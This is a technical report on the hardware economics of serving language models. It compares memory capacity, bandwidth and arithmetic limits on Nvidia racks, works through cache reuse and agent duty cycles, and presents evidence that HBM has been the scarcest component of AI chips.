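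At 35 tokens per second and 576 TB per second of bandwidth, a rack can use up to 16.5 TB of memory. The number of sessions and the length of their contexts don't change this limit, because a longer context adds as many bytes to read as to store. The GB200 rack has 13.4 TB and can use all of it. The GB300 rack has 20.7 TB and can't, because Nvidia enlarged the memory by more than half without adding bandwidth. At 30% of rated bandwidth, the limit falls to 4.9 TB, and neither rack can use all its memory.

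| System | HBM | Bandwidth | One full read | Tokens per second per session with memory full | Same, at 30% of rated bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 processor | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 24 ms | 41 | 12 |
| GB200 rack | 13.4 TB | 576 TB/s | 23 ms | 43 | 13 |
| GB300 rack | 20.7 TB | 576 TB/s | 36 ms | 28 | 8 |
| Rubin processor | 288 GB | 20 TB/s | 14 ms | 69 | 21 |

The H100 row comes from Erdil's *Inference Economics of Language Models* (2025). Erdil argues that above 41 tokens per second, unlimited memory would not make it cheaper to serve a model on an H100, and that efficient setups on Nvidia hardware are generally not short of memory. A footnote makes an exception for speculative decoding, which produces several tokens per step.

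Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia Research (2025) reach nearly the same speed with a fuller model, LIMINAL, in *Efficient LLM Inference*. They modelled an idealised processor with 96 GB of memory and 4 TB per second of bandwidth, and added sessions until the memory was full. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, each session got 41 to 43 tokens per second, whichever of three AI models they ran and whether 8, 32 or 128 processors worked together. At that bandwidth, a processor can read its full memory about 42 times per second.

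Chip designers may aim for this balance. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX and previously worked on Google's AI processors, gave a lecture on serving for Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. According to *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), his rule is that a server should read its entire HBM once per step, so the natural length of a step is capacity divided by bandwidth, or about 15 milliseconds for Nvidia's Rubin generation. A processor with much more memory than the rule suggests could hold extra sessions but would have to run all of them more slowly.

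### Can arithmetic limit decode?

LIMINAL, which covers only decode, uses the same timing rule as Epoch AI and adds a delay for synchronising the processors. To see which resource limits a model, Davies and colleagues calculate its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it reads. Their idealised processor can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a model with a lower intensity is limited by memory bandwidth.

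The results for batches of 32 sessions are far below 560:

| Context (tokens) | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 59 | 63 | 8 |
| 32,000 | 29 | 51 | 31 |
| 128,000 | 20 | 41 | 90 |

The Llama figures fall as the context grows, and the DeepSeek figures rise. At long contexts, attention dominates the work. The ratio of attention arithmetic to cached bytes is 32 for Llama 3 405B and 512 for DeepSeek-V3, whose latent attention stores few bytes but does a lot of arithmetic with them. In LIMINAL's formulas, the ratio for latent attention with an 8-bit cache is four times the number of attention heads. Kimi K2.6 has 64 heads, so its ratio is 256, half DeepSeek-V3's. Bandwidth should therefore limit Kimi's decode at any context length, once reading the cache takes most of the time.

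Erdil concludes instead that arithmetic tends to limit models with latent attention at long contexts. The disagreement is small, because DeepSeek-V3's 512 operations per byte read is within 10% of the idealised processor's 560, so small differences in real efficiency would decide which limit applies. With Epoch AI's calibration, a GB200 rack can do about 1,350 operations per byte read, which suggests that bandwidth is the limit.

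Arithmetic does limit decode in a few cases. Davies and colleagues find that it becomes the limit on all three of their DRAM-based designs when DeepSeek-V3 serves large batches with short contexts. The caches are then small, and many sessions share each byte of weights.

Prefill is the more common cause of an arithmetic shortage. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerfBench*, put the dividing line for an H100 at 295 operations per byte. They calculate 51 for chat and 2,366 for coding agents, which send long inputs and get short outputs.

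### What the late-2025 fleet could hold and what it could run

Epoch AI applies its calibrated model to all 48,000 GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025. Together, the racks could produce about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Dividing these totals by 35 gives the throughput ceiling. The capacity ceiling comes from the racks' total memory of about 0.80 EB, with one copy of the weights in each rack.

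| Input (tokens) | Sessions that fit in memory | Sessions that can run at 35 tokens per second | Share of resident sessions that can run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.8 billion | 570 million | 21% |
| 25,000 | 880 million | 170 million | 20% |
| 128,000 | 170 million | 14 million | 8% |

The throughput ceiling is about a fifth of the capacity ceiling at the two shorter input lengths and a twelfth at the longest. If every session held in memory generated at once, each would get about 7 tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs and 3 with 128,000-token inputs.

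The large gap at 128,000 tokens comes from prefill, the step in which the model reads the input. By Epoch AI's formulas, and assuming that 8-bit arithmetic runs at half the speed of 4-bit, a GB200 rack at its full rated speed needs about 102 milliseconds to read one input of that length. The arithmetic for the 1,000-token reply takes about 3 milliseconds. Reading accounts for 97% of the arithmetic, and most of that is attention.

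These ceilings assume that every user's input is new to the server. That fits a question about a newly uploaded document, but it poorly describes a long conversation or an agent halfway through a task.

### Reusing text the server has already read

A resident session needs prefill only for the new part of each turn, because the cache for its earlier text is already in HBM. For simplicity, Epoch AI models requests as single turns, so the processors in its model recompute the entire input every time. Its ceiling of 14 million is therefore too low for ongoing resident sessions.

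Epoch AI's calibration can also give a ceiling for decode alone. With *N* sessions of 128,000 tokens on a rack, one step takes

5 ms + (500 GB + *N* × 4.5 GB) ÷ (0.30 × 576 TB/s).

A speed of 35 tokens per second allows 28.6 milliseconds per step, which gives *N* ≈ 790 sessions per rack. Both kinds of rack have the same bandwidth, so the 48,000 racks could run about 38 million sessions. That is 2.7 times the figure without reuse but only 22% of the sessions that fit in memory. The limit is now bandwidth instead of arithmetic.

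In the Microsoft records that Arya and colleagues analysed, consecutive calls to the same endpoint reused 89% of the context on average. At that rate, the input of a 128,000-token turn would need about 11 milliseconds of arithmetic, compared with 102 without reuse. The processors could do most of that work while they wait for memory during decode.

Agents depend on this reuse much more than Epoch AI's requests do. In the traces that Lau and colleagues collected, the median request from a coding agent had about 10,000 tokens of input and only 32 of output. Without reuse, the processors would have to reread the whole context for every few dozen tokens the agent wrote.

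When a server has suspended a session, reusing its cache is limited by how fast the server can load it from storage. *DualPath* (2026) finds that loading caches, not arithmetic, limits agent workloads on servers that handle prefill and decode separately. For DeepSeek-V3.2, such workloads need about 22 GB of cache for every million billion operations. A GB200 rack doing 8-bit arithmetic at 65% of its rated speed would have to load about 5 TB per second to keep up, as much as a hundred 50 GB-per-second links can carry. A server can avoid this loading by keeping the cache in HBM, but that uses up memory capacity.

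### Producing more tokens from each read

*Speculative decoding* uses a small, fast model to guess the next few tokens. The large model then checks all the guesses in one step and keeps those that match what it would have produced, up to the first one it rejects. Erdil explains that the procedure can give exactly the same distribution of text as the large model alone. If the small model proposes *γ* tokens and the large model accepts each with probability *α*, the average number of tokens per step is

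(1 − *α*^*γ*) ÷ (1 − *α*).

With four proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is 2.95 tokens. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90% between pairs of Llama 3 models. Epoch AI likewise assumes a threefold gain in decode speed, based on the best current implementations. It estimates the gain in total throughput at 1.6 to 2 times, because speculation does not speed up prefill.

With three tokens per step, the rack needs only a third as many full reads in the capacity-bandwidth test. At 30% of rated bandwidth, it could use 14.8 TB at 35 tokens per second, so the GB200 rack passes and the GB300 rack still fails. The decode formula gives the same result. A rack could run about 3,000 sessions of 128,000 tokens, which is more than the 2,870 that fit in a GB200 rack but about two-thirds of the number that fit in a GB300 rack. The whole fleet could run about 140 million of the 170 million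 sessions that fit, if it reuses all of their earlier text.

*Sparse attention*, as in GLM-5.2, reduces how much of the cache the processors read at each step. Based on the cache sizes that Wang, Wu and colleagues give for the model, at 128,000 tokens the processors would read about 184 MB of cache for the 2,048 selected tokens and 688 MB of index, if each step scans the whole index. Together, that is 7% of the 12.2 GB stored. At 8,000 tokens, they would still read 30%, because 2,048 tokens are a quarter of the text.

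Sparse attention would also help in prefill. Attention takes about nine-tenths of the arithmetic for reading a 128,000-token input to Kimi K2.6, and a sparse version would avoid most of that work. Sparse attention would not raise the capacity ceiling, because it does not shrink the stored cache, so models that use it are more likely than others to run out of memory first.

*Slower sessions* have the same effect. An agent that works overnight may not need 35 tokens per second. At 10 tokens per second and 30% of rated bandwidth, a rack can use 17.3 TB of memory.

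The next table repeats the test with one change at a time, starting from 35 tokens per second, 30% of rated bandwidth and one token per step. It leaves out the fixed delay in each step.

| Change | Memory the rack can use | GB200 (13.4 TB) | GB300 (20.7 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 TB | Fails | Fails |
| Three tokens per step | 14.8 TB | Passes | Fails |
| 10 tokens per second | 17.3 TB | Passes | Fails |
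| 20% of sessions generating | 24.7 TB | Passes | Passes |
| Sparse attention, 128,000 tokens | 69 TB | Passes | Passes |

A rack that passes the test has enough bandwidth to use all of its memory, so memory capacity sets the limit unless arithmetic runs out first.

### The break-even duty cycle

The test so far assumes that all sessions generate at once. If they generate only a share *d* of the time, and the rest of the time their caches sit unread, the processors need to read only *d* times as many bytes. The break-even duty cycle is the value of *d* at which memory and throughput run out together:

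break-even duty cycle = sessions that can run at once ÷ sessions that fit in memory.

Below it, capacity is the limit. For the late-2025 fleet with 128,000 tokens per session, it is

- 8% if the servers recompute every input, as in Epoch AI's model
- 22% if they reuse all earlier text and produce one token per step
- about 82% if they reuse all earlier text and produce three tokens per step

For 8,000-token sessions that recompute every input, it is 21%.

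Arya and colleagues calculated a duty cycle of 5.6% for a research agent whose cache never leaves memory. That is below all of these break-even values, so capacity would be the limit at every context length. Releasing caches after an idle hour cut peak memory by a factor of 3.6. If average memory use fell by as much, the duty cycle would rise to about 20%, which is well above the first break-even value, close to the second and far below the third.

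Two other studies suggest that agents will put more pressure on memory. *Lachesis* (2026) reports that an agent's peak context is 29 times as long as a chatbot's, and that a session holds several contexts at once when a lead agent delegates work to others. *MemExplorer* (2026) finds that agents sharply increase the need for capacity but only moderately increase the need for bandwidth.

Idle time and short outputs could explain that difference. Longer contexts alone would not, because each decode step reads every cached byte. A lead agent waiting for its helpers stores a long context without reading it, and an agent that writes 32 tokens per request reads its cache only 32 times before the next pause. Evidence about peak contexts therefore shows that agents need a lot of memory, but not whether memory runs out before bandwidth.

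Operators can also raise the duty cycle by suspending idle sessions, until throughput becomes the limit again. Memory capacity is a firm limit only when moving caches in and out takes too long or uses too much of the bandwidth to storage.

### A queueing model with limited memory

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) models how many requests per second a server can accept before its queue grows without limit. It measures memory in tokens and adds up the memory a request occupies over its lifetime. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, read in two chunks of 500, occupies 500 and then 1,000 tokens during prefill. Its memory then grows by one token at each of the 200 decode steps, from 1,001 to 1,200, for a total of 221,600 token-steps.

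If the memory holds *M* tokens and each step takes *b* seconds, the highest rate the server can sustain is

requests per second = *M* ÷ (*b* × average lifetime use).

With room for 131,000 tokens and steps of 37 milliseconds, the server could sustain about 16 of these requests per second. The paper proves that above the maximum rate, the queue grows under any scheduling policy. At rates slightly below the maximum, the queue stays stable as long as the server admits new requests whenever they fit. The margin, usually small, is the size of the largest request divided by *M*.

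In tests with Llama 3 8B on Nvidia A100 processors, the formula's predicted rate was within 2 to 8% of the measured rate for four mixes of input and output lengths. The difference was 8% for a set of long documents and 3% for eight processors working in parallel. These results are good evidence that the formula predicts a given server's output when its memory is full.

The formula cannot show that adding memory would help. Its maximum rate rises in proportion to *M* because Nie and colleagues treat *b* as a constant, which they measure on each server with its memory nearly full. A server with twice the memory would hold twice as much cache in a full batch, so each step would need about twice as much reading and attention arithmetic. That would raise *b*, and the rate would barely change.

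The measured steps took between 34 and 43 milliseconds. A session that gets one token per step would receive 23 to 30 tokens per second, less than the 35 that Epoch AI requires. To reach 35, the operator would have to run fewer sessions and leave some of the memory empty.

The analysis assumes that the server frees a request's cache as soon as it finishes the last token, and that moving caches to ordinary memory has no overhead. If each cache sat idle in high-bandwidth memory for nine times as long as it was in active use, its lifetime memory use would rise about tenfold, and the maximum rate would fall to about a tenth.

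### How the balance could change by 2030

Epoch AI estimates that the world's arithmetic capacity for AI is growing 3.4-fold per year and its memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. It expects the number of tokens the world can produce to follow the slower of the two. On the middle path for HBM output, the stock of memory grows more slowly than either, by a factor of 2.1 in 2026, 1.8 in 2027 and 1.5 in 2028.

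If both trends held from the late-2025 fleet onward, and without any reuse, the throughput ceiling would reach the capacity ceiling during 2028 for sessions with 8,000 tokens and during 2029 for sessions with 128,000. After that, memory capacity would run out first even if every session generated all the time.

The two trends are unlikely to hold together, because AI processors need HBM. For arithmetic capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year while memory grows 1.8-fold, arithmetic per byte of HBM would have to nearly double every year. That ratio hardly changed between the GB200 and GB300 racks, at 54 and 52 million billion operations per second for each terabyte. If it stays there, the throughput ceiling for new inputs will remain a fifth to a twelfth of the capacity ceiling, however much HBM the world makes.

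Memory bandwidth is growing faster than capacity. A Rubin processor can read its whole memory 69 times per second at its rated speed, against 28 times for a GB300 rack. With three tokens per step and 30% of rated bandwidth, it would comfortably pass the test at 35 tokens per second. Decode on such processors would be more likely to run out of memory than bandwidth, while prefill of new text would still be limited by arithmetic.

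## Measurements: what limits the number of sessions on real servers

Researchers have counted how many sessions fit on small servers and recorded what happens when more arrive. When HBM is full, new sessions wait in a queue. When the slower memory behind it is also full, the server deletes the caches of suspended sessions and has to recompute them, which takes much more compute. Duty cycles measured from logs of coding agents range from 3% to 41%, depending on how long a server keeps an idle cache.

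### The cache pool on one processor

When vLLM starts, it loads the model's weights, reserves most of the remaining HBM as a pool for caches and reports the pool's size in tokens. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, loaded Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on one H100 and let vLLM use 85% of its 80 GB. The pool came to 245,088 tokens at every context limit Verma tried. Dividing it by the length of a session gives the number of sessions that fit:

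| Tokens per session | Sessions that fit |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 119 |
| 8,192 | 29 |
| 16,384 | 14 |
| 32,768 | 7 |

Verma calculated these counts by division rather than by adding sessions until one failed. Depending on its software and settings, a server that receives a 120th session of 2,048 tokens might queue it, reject it, run out of memory, or pause a running session and recompute that session's cache later. Real sessions also vary in length and grow as the model generates tokens, so Verma recommends leaving headroom and running a realistic load test.

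The pool is about the expected size. vLLM could use 68 GB, of which the model's 14 billion weights take up 28 GB at 16 bits each. The remaining 40 GB works out to about 163 KB per token. Kimi K2.6 needs only 35 KB per token with an 8-bit cache, so the same 40 GB would hold 34 caches of 32,768 tokens instead of seven.

A session that fits in memory may still run too slowly. In an experiment in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, a session with 10,000 tokens of context received a token every 8.0 ms when it had the server to itself. Adding one session with 128,000 tokens to the batch lengthened the interval to 11.1 ms, and adding two lengthened it to 14.4 ms, so each long session added about 3.2 ms. If that increase stayed constant, every session would run at about 37 tokens per second with six long sessions in the batch, and a seventh would lower the speed below the 35 that Epoch AI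 requires in its model.

### Running sessions and remembered sessions

In *LoomKV*, Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) pushed a server past its limits in two ways. LoomKV compresses caches without changing their values, but the runs without compression better show what a server can hold. The server had two Nvidia H800 processors and ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that stores 96 KB of cache per token. The team replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with their original pauses, keeping 64 sessions live at a time.

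The caches of the 64 sessions totaled 641 GB, about 10 GB each. The server had 108 GB of HBM for caches, enough for about 11 sessions. It also kept copies in 400 GB of ordinary memory and on a solid-state drive, and loaded a session's cache back into HBM when its next request arrived.

In one experiment, the team varied the space on the drive. With a total of 1,200 GB of ordinary memory and drive space, the server answered 9.4 requests per minute within its speed targets of 2 seconds for the first token and at most 40 ms between later tokens. With 1,040 GB, it answered 4.6. The 13% cut in storage halved the number of requests answered on time because the share of input tokens that the server found in a cache fell from 84% to 55%, and it had to recompute the rest. Including requests that finished late, the server processed 12,200 input tokens per second with 1,040 GB and 27,500 with 2,400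 GB.

The drop is steep because the server deleted whichever cache it had used least recently. When 64 agents take turns, that cache often belongs to an agent about to return. The server also kept duplicate copies in ordinary memory and on the drive, so it needed about 1.8 times as much space as the live caches. In a simulation by Zhu, Sheng and colleagues, keeping only one copy of each cache moved the drop to between 720 and 840 GB.

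In the other experiment, the drive had 2 TB, enough to store every session. The team changed only the admission limit, the number of requests allowed into the server at once.

| Admission limit | Running, on average | Waiting, on average | Requests per minute within targets | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | up to 8 | none | 15.1 | 27,500 | 38 |
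| 12 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 28,700 | 29 |
| 16 | 11.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 28,500 | 26 |

When the limit on admitted requests rose from 12 to 16, on average only 0.8 more ran and 2.9 more waited. The server levelled off at about 11 running sessions, the number its HBM should hold. Overload can also stall a server. This happened to the uncompressed server with about half as much HBM for caches, when a few long sessions that had loaded but not started filled most of the pool.

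A session could run only when its whole cache was in HBM, so the server could store 64 sessions but run only 11 at once. Adding drive space increased only the number it could store.

Extra HBM helped, but mainly by shortening the queue. In runs with 28 GB of HBM for caches on each processor, enlarging the pool by a third cut the average queue from 2.5 requests to 1.3 and raised the number answered on time from 6.5 to 11.5 per minute. Yet the server processed only 3% more input tokens per second, and each running session became slower, because the server was close to its throughput limit as well as its capacity limit. The speeds in the table also suggest this, since at 35 tokens per second the server could run only about nine of the 11 sessions that fit.

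### Reloading or recomputing a suspended session

LoomKV's server copies each 128-token block of cache to ordinary memory and the drive soon after computing it. When a session pauses, the server can immediately give that session's HBM to another, because a copy already exists. When the next request arrives, the server finds the longest opening stretch of its text that is still cached and copies that cache back into HBM.

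Reloading a cache from ordinary memory is quick. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues loaded one of 110,000 tokens, about 11 GB, in 117 to 141 ms while another program kept the processor busy. Compressing the cache to 71% of its original size cut the time to 90 ms.

Recomputing the cache takes far longer than reloading it. In the runs that lost about half of their cached input, the server recomputed roughly 6,000 tokens per second while also generating answers. At that rate, recomputing 110,000 tokens would take about 18 seconds. Some users would have noticed the delay, since in the run with 1,040 GB of storage a tenth of requests waited 19 seconds or more for their first token. Even a drive that reads 5 GB per second could reload the cache in about two seconds, so this server should reload whenever it still has a copy.

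The harder choice is how long to keep the copy. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* covers 35,037 sessions of a coding agent in one day of commercial use. The service deleted a cache after five minutes without use, but most pauses lasted between one and ten minutes, so 59.4% of sessions lost their cache at least once. Rebuilding deleted caches accounted for 31.5% of the total estimated cost at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Keeping caches longer would avoid much of this rebuilding but take more storage.

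### How much of the time agents generate

The best public evidence on duty cycles comes from Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*. They released logs of 4,265 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from the everyday work of 43 developers between September 2025 and June 2026.

The median model call read about 119,000 tokens from a cache, added 875 new ones and produced 214 output tokens. These sessions are close to the 128,000-token case in the ceiling calculations and much longer than the 25,000-token average that Epoch AI cites for coding agents.

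Across all the logs, 95.7% of input tokens came from a cache. The share was 97.5% for calls that followed a tool's result and 84.4% for calls that followed a user's message, because people often take longer to reply than services keep a cache. Cache misses still made the services process 3.8 times as many tokens as the new text required.

The duty cycle depends on how long the cache stays in HBM:

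| Time the cache stays in HBM | Share of that time spent generating |
|---|---|
| The whole session, including long breaks | 3.3% |
| As above, but at most one hour of each break | 14.5% |
| Only while the agent is working on a request | 41% |

For sessions of 128,000 tokens that reuse their earlier text, the break-even duty cycle on late-2025 racks was about 22% with one token per step and 82% with three. A server that kept caches for an hour would be below both values, so it would run out of memory before bandwidth. A server that kept caches only while the agent was working would run out of bandwidth first with one token per step and memory first with three.

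The measured shares probably overstate the time spent generating, because Zhu, Jacob and colleagues timed each call from the last input to the last output, which includes queueing, prefill and network delays. Codex produced a median of 61 tokens per second after it started writing, but only 34 when they included the wait beforehand. Nearly half of the time counted as generation for Codex may therefore be waiting.

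Slow tool calls account for much of the idle time within a request. In the logs, calls longer than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. The average call took about 17 seconds, so the long ones must have averaged about six minutes. A server that suspended a session once its tool had run for a minute would recover roughly 70% of the tool time and would have to reload the session after only one call in 25. The duty cycle during a request would rise from 41% to about 70%.

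A server that could predict the length of a call would not need to wait a minute. *CacheWise* (2026) reports that the type of tool and its arguments give some indication of how long a call will take. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues find that the type alone predicts this poorly, since the same command can take milliseconds or minutes. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) finds that consecutive pauses in one session often differ widely.

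*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) proposes that tools report their progress while they run. This cut the 90th-percentile delay (the delay that a tenth of calls exceed) before the first token after a tool call by about 21%. Perfect knowledge of tool times would have done little better, so the gain from better predictions looks modest next to the gain from having a copy to reload.

### Keeping the caches of running sessions in ordinary memory

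Some servers can run a session without holding its whole cache in HBM. Wang, Wu and colleagues did this with GLM-5.2, whose sparse attention uses only 2,048 earlier tokens at each step. Their system, FlashOffloading, keeps the full cache in ordinary memory and a copy of up to about a quarter of it in HBM. If the model selects a token that isn't in HBM, the processor fetches it during the attention calculation, so it can keep computing while it waits.

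They tested it on 64 of Huawei's Ascend 910C dies, half for prefill and half for decode. Requests arrived in one burst, and the test fixed the share of reusable input at 90%. Each pair of decode dies handled its own batch of sessions:

| Input (tokens) | Sessions per pair of dies | Total output tokens per second | Tokens per second per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 | 4 → 12 | 3,787 → 6,358 | 59 → 33 |
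| 128,000 | 2 → 6 | 1,928 → 3,692 | 60 → 38 |
| 256,000 | 1 → 2 | 994 → 1,397 | 62 → 44 |

Before offloading, memory was the limit, because each pair of dies ran out of room while its sessions were still getting about 60 tokens per second. With offloading, three times as many sessions of 64,000 tokens ran at once, but total output rose by only 68%. Fifteen sessions would have fitted, but the team ran 12 to keep the speed acceptable, so throughput had replaced memory as the limit. Offloading also made sessions of 512,000 and a million tokens possible, because even one had been too large for a pair of dies.

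The system used speculative decoding and produced about 3.7 tokens per step, out of a possible four. That is more than the threefold gain Epoch AI assumes, though the artificial test may have produced unusually predictable text.

Offloading doesn't reduce the total memory a session needs. At 12 sessions of 64,000 tokens per pair, the decode dies needed about 1.2 TB of ordinary memory for caches. But HBM takes about three times as many wafers per byte as other DRAM, so moving caches out of it would let the same factories support more sessions. Wang, Wu and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, argue that future AI processors could ship with less HBM. Offloading works best for models with sparse attention, because a model that reads its whole cache at every step would have to fetch all of it over a link that *SPLASH* (2026) puts at roughly a hundredth of HBM's bandwidth.

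### High-bandwidth flash

Memory makers have proposed high-bandwidth flash, a stack that would sit beside the processor like HBM but contain flash dies instead of DRAM. According to *SlipStream* (2026), it would have 16 times the capacity of HBM at a similar read bandwidth. Writing to it would be 100 to 1,000 times slower than writing to HBM, and a read could take up to 20 microseconds, 20 times as long as from HBM. Flash also wears out after a limited number of writes.

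Because writes to the flash are slow, *SlipStream* uses it only for weights, which a server writes just once. That would free much of the HBM on small servers, where a large model's weights can fill most of it. It would free little in a full GB300 rack, where a Kimi-sized model's weights take up only 2.4% of the memory.

Putting caches in flash would free more HBM but cause more wear. Wang, Xue and colleagues use DeepSeek's published traffic to estimate that each processor would write 23 to 27 TB of cache per day. They calculate that 1 TB of the most durable type of flash could withstand about 55 TB of writes per day for five years. But at the same traffic, a model that needs 250 KB per token, as Qwen3-32B does, would exceed that limit, writing about 87 TB per day during prefill.

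FlashAccel, a proposed processor, would have six flash stacks alongside its HBM and a predicted 2.49 times the throughput per processor of an HBM-only design. The prediction assumes a latency limit of 100 ms, so a session that received one token per step could run as slowly as 10 tokens per second. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) describes the practical benefits of high-bandwidth flash for model serving as still largely unexplored.

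High-bandwidth flash could keep many more idle sessions close to the processor, but its read speed means it would do much less to raise the number that can generate at once. *Beyond Capacity* (2026) cites a flash stack with 512 GB and a read bandwidth of 1.6 TB per second. Reading all of it once would take 0.32 seconds, compared with about 0.03 seconds for a 48 GB stack of HBM4. If live caches filled the flash stack and every session read its whole cache for each token, each would get about three tokens per second. *SPLASH* similarly finds that systems with only HBM need extra processors to get enough memory capacity, while systems with flash need them to get enough bandwidth.

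### From small servers to large services

Most of these tests used one or two processors and models with 8 to 30 billion weights. On Verma's H100, weights took up about 40% of the memory that vLLM could use, a far larger share than in a rack, so the number of sessions per processor can't be scaled up directly to a rack.

Large systems also have delays that a small server avoids. In the 64-die test, the decode dies had to wait for one another at every step before exchanging data between experts. With 12 sessions of 64,000 tokens per pair, this wait took about 42 ms of a roughly 115 ms step.

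Verma tried running prefill and decode on separate processors within one server and found it slower than running them together. Even 30 short requests had not finished after six minutes, because every cache had to pass through the server's ordinary memory. Verma concluded that the method needs several servers and a fast network between them. Wang, Wu and colleagues used that arrangement successfully on four servers.

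Real services also handle many more sessions, and their demand is less regular. *Capture the lifecycle* describes two coding agents, both run by a large cloud provider, that together peaked at more than 27,000 active sessions, about 400 times as many as in the LoomKV test. A test on one server also can't show how often sessions return to the machine that holds their cache.

The developers' logs come from much larger commercial services, but they don't record where the caches were. *Coda* (2026) replays the logs on a modelled service and finds that the caches of returning sessions are spread across HBM and slower storage, and that their locations keep changing. This result depends on the modelled service, which may differ from the ones Anthropic and OpenAI run.

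Zhu, Jacob and colleagues found that the services running Claude and GPT-5.5 usually reprocess the model's previous answer as new input at the next call, even though the cache for that answer existed while the model was writing it. They suggest that the machines doing decode load each cache from shared storage and discard their additions to it. In that case, a session would leave the decode machines' HBM at the end of every call, however short the pause, and most of the sessions in that memory would be generating. Throughput would then limit such a service even though its agents spend most of their time waiting.

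## Market evidence: which component has limited the supply of AI chips

HBM became the scarcest component of AI chips during 2025, and most evidence from late 2026 suggests that it still is. The shortage limits how many chips manufacturers can build, but it does not show that a finished chip has too little memory for the sessions it could run.

Each AI processor has a fixed amount of HBM, so a shortage of HBM also reduces the arithmetic and bandwidth that reach data centres. Suppose Nvidia cannot build 1,000 GB300 racks because it lacks 20.7 million GB of HBM. With a Kimi-sized model, each rack would have held 4,488 sessions of 128,000 tokens and could have run about 790 of them at once at 35 tokens per second, reusing all their earlier text. The shortage therefore removes enough memory for 4.5 million sessions and the capacity to run 790,000 at once, even though no existing rack is short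 of memory.

If Nvidia had instead put the same HBM into taller stacks on existing racks, those racks could have held 4.6 million more sessions, but they could not have run more sessions at that speed because taller stacks add capacity without adding bandwidth.

### How Epoch AI estimates component use

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its AI Chip Components dataset tracks HBM, advanced logic wafers and advanced packaging through 2024 and 2025. Logic wafers carry a processor's arithmetic circuits, and advanced packaging mounts the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, makes most of the world's advanced logic wafers and packages nearly all leading AI chips.

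The dataset covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For each component, Epoch AI calculates

share of supply used = chips made × amount needed per chip ÷ world supply.

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips mostly from company revenue. It dates a chip's HBM and packaging to about eight weeks before the chip's sale, and its logic to about ten weeks before. It also counts chips that companies built but did not sell, such as the 600,000 to 700,000 H20 processors that Nvidia was left with when the US restricted their export to China in April 2025.

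Epoch AI estimates packaging supply by drawing a straight line between analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue from each manufacturing process by an estimated price per wafer, then scales the result up to include other makers. It measures HBM supply in dollars, using Micron's figures for the total market.

To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different values for prices, manufacturing losses and delays. It considers the annual figures more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when each company built up its inventory. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because estimates also vary that much with the method. An earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2025 gave the four designers over 90% of packaging and about 12% of logic, compared with 87% and 10% in the newer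 dataset. TrendForce's figures put the same four companies' combined share of HBM at 95%, while Epoch AI's put it at 90%.

### From packaging to memory

Packaging was the tightest input around the end of 2024. The four designers were then using nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity, but only about two-thirds of the world's HBM.

| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 | All of 2025 |
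|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% | 87% |
| HBM | 64% | 85% | 97% | 90% |

TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month over 2025. The four designers' share of that capacity fell to 83% in the second quarter and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from 66% in 2024 to 90% in 2025.

The fall in packaging use may partly reflect the HBM shortage. TSMC cannot finish a package without its memory stacks, so missing HBM may have left some packaging lines with spare capacity. The remaining 14% to 17% also includes chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track.

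A high share of HBM does not prove a shortage either, since the four designers might just be the main customers. Their share also rose partly because US export controls cut sales to China. Epoch AI estimates that other buyers spent about $5.9 billion on HBM in 2024 and $3.5 billion in 2025. If those buyers had spent $5.9 billion again in 2025 and the total market that year had been the same size, the four designers' share would still have risen to 83%. Most of the increase therefore came from growth in the designers' own purchases.

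Buyers' behaviour is stronger evidence of a shortage. SK Hynix and Micron sold out of HBM for 2025. By May 2026, large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the machines that print the finest circuits, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). These customers would have little reason to make such offers if they could buy enough HBM elsewhere.

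Logic wafers were easier to get than HBM or advanced packaging. The four designers used about 7% of the world's most advanced wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025, and Apple alone probably used more of TSMC's newest type of wafer than all four together. AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding phone and computer makers, but they could not get more HBM or advanced packaging this way because AI chips already used most of the supply.

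### What the cost figures add

Memory also takes up a growing share of what AI chips cost to make. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the four designers.

| Component | Spending in 2024 | Spending in 2025 | Share of cost, Q1 2024 | Share of cost, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 19% | 15% |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 14% | 13% |
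| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 15% | 10% |

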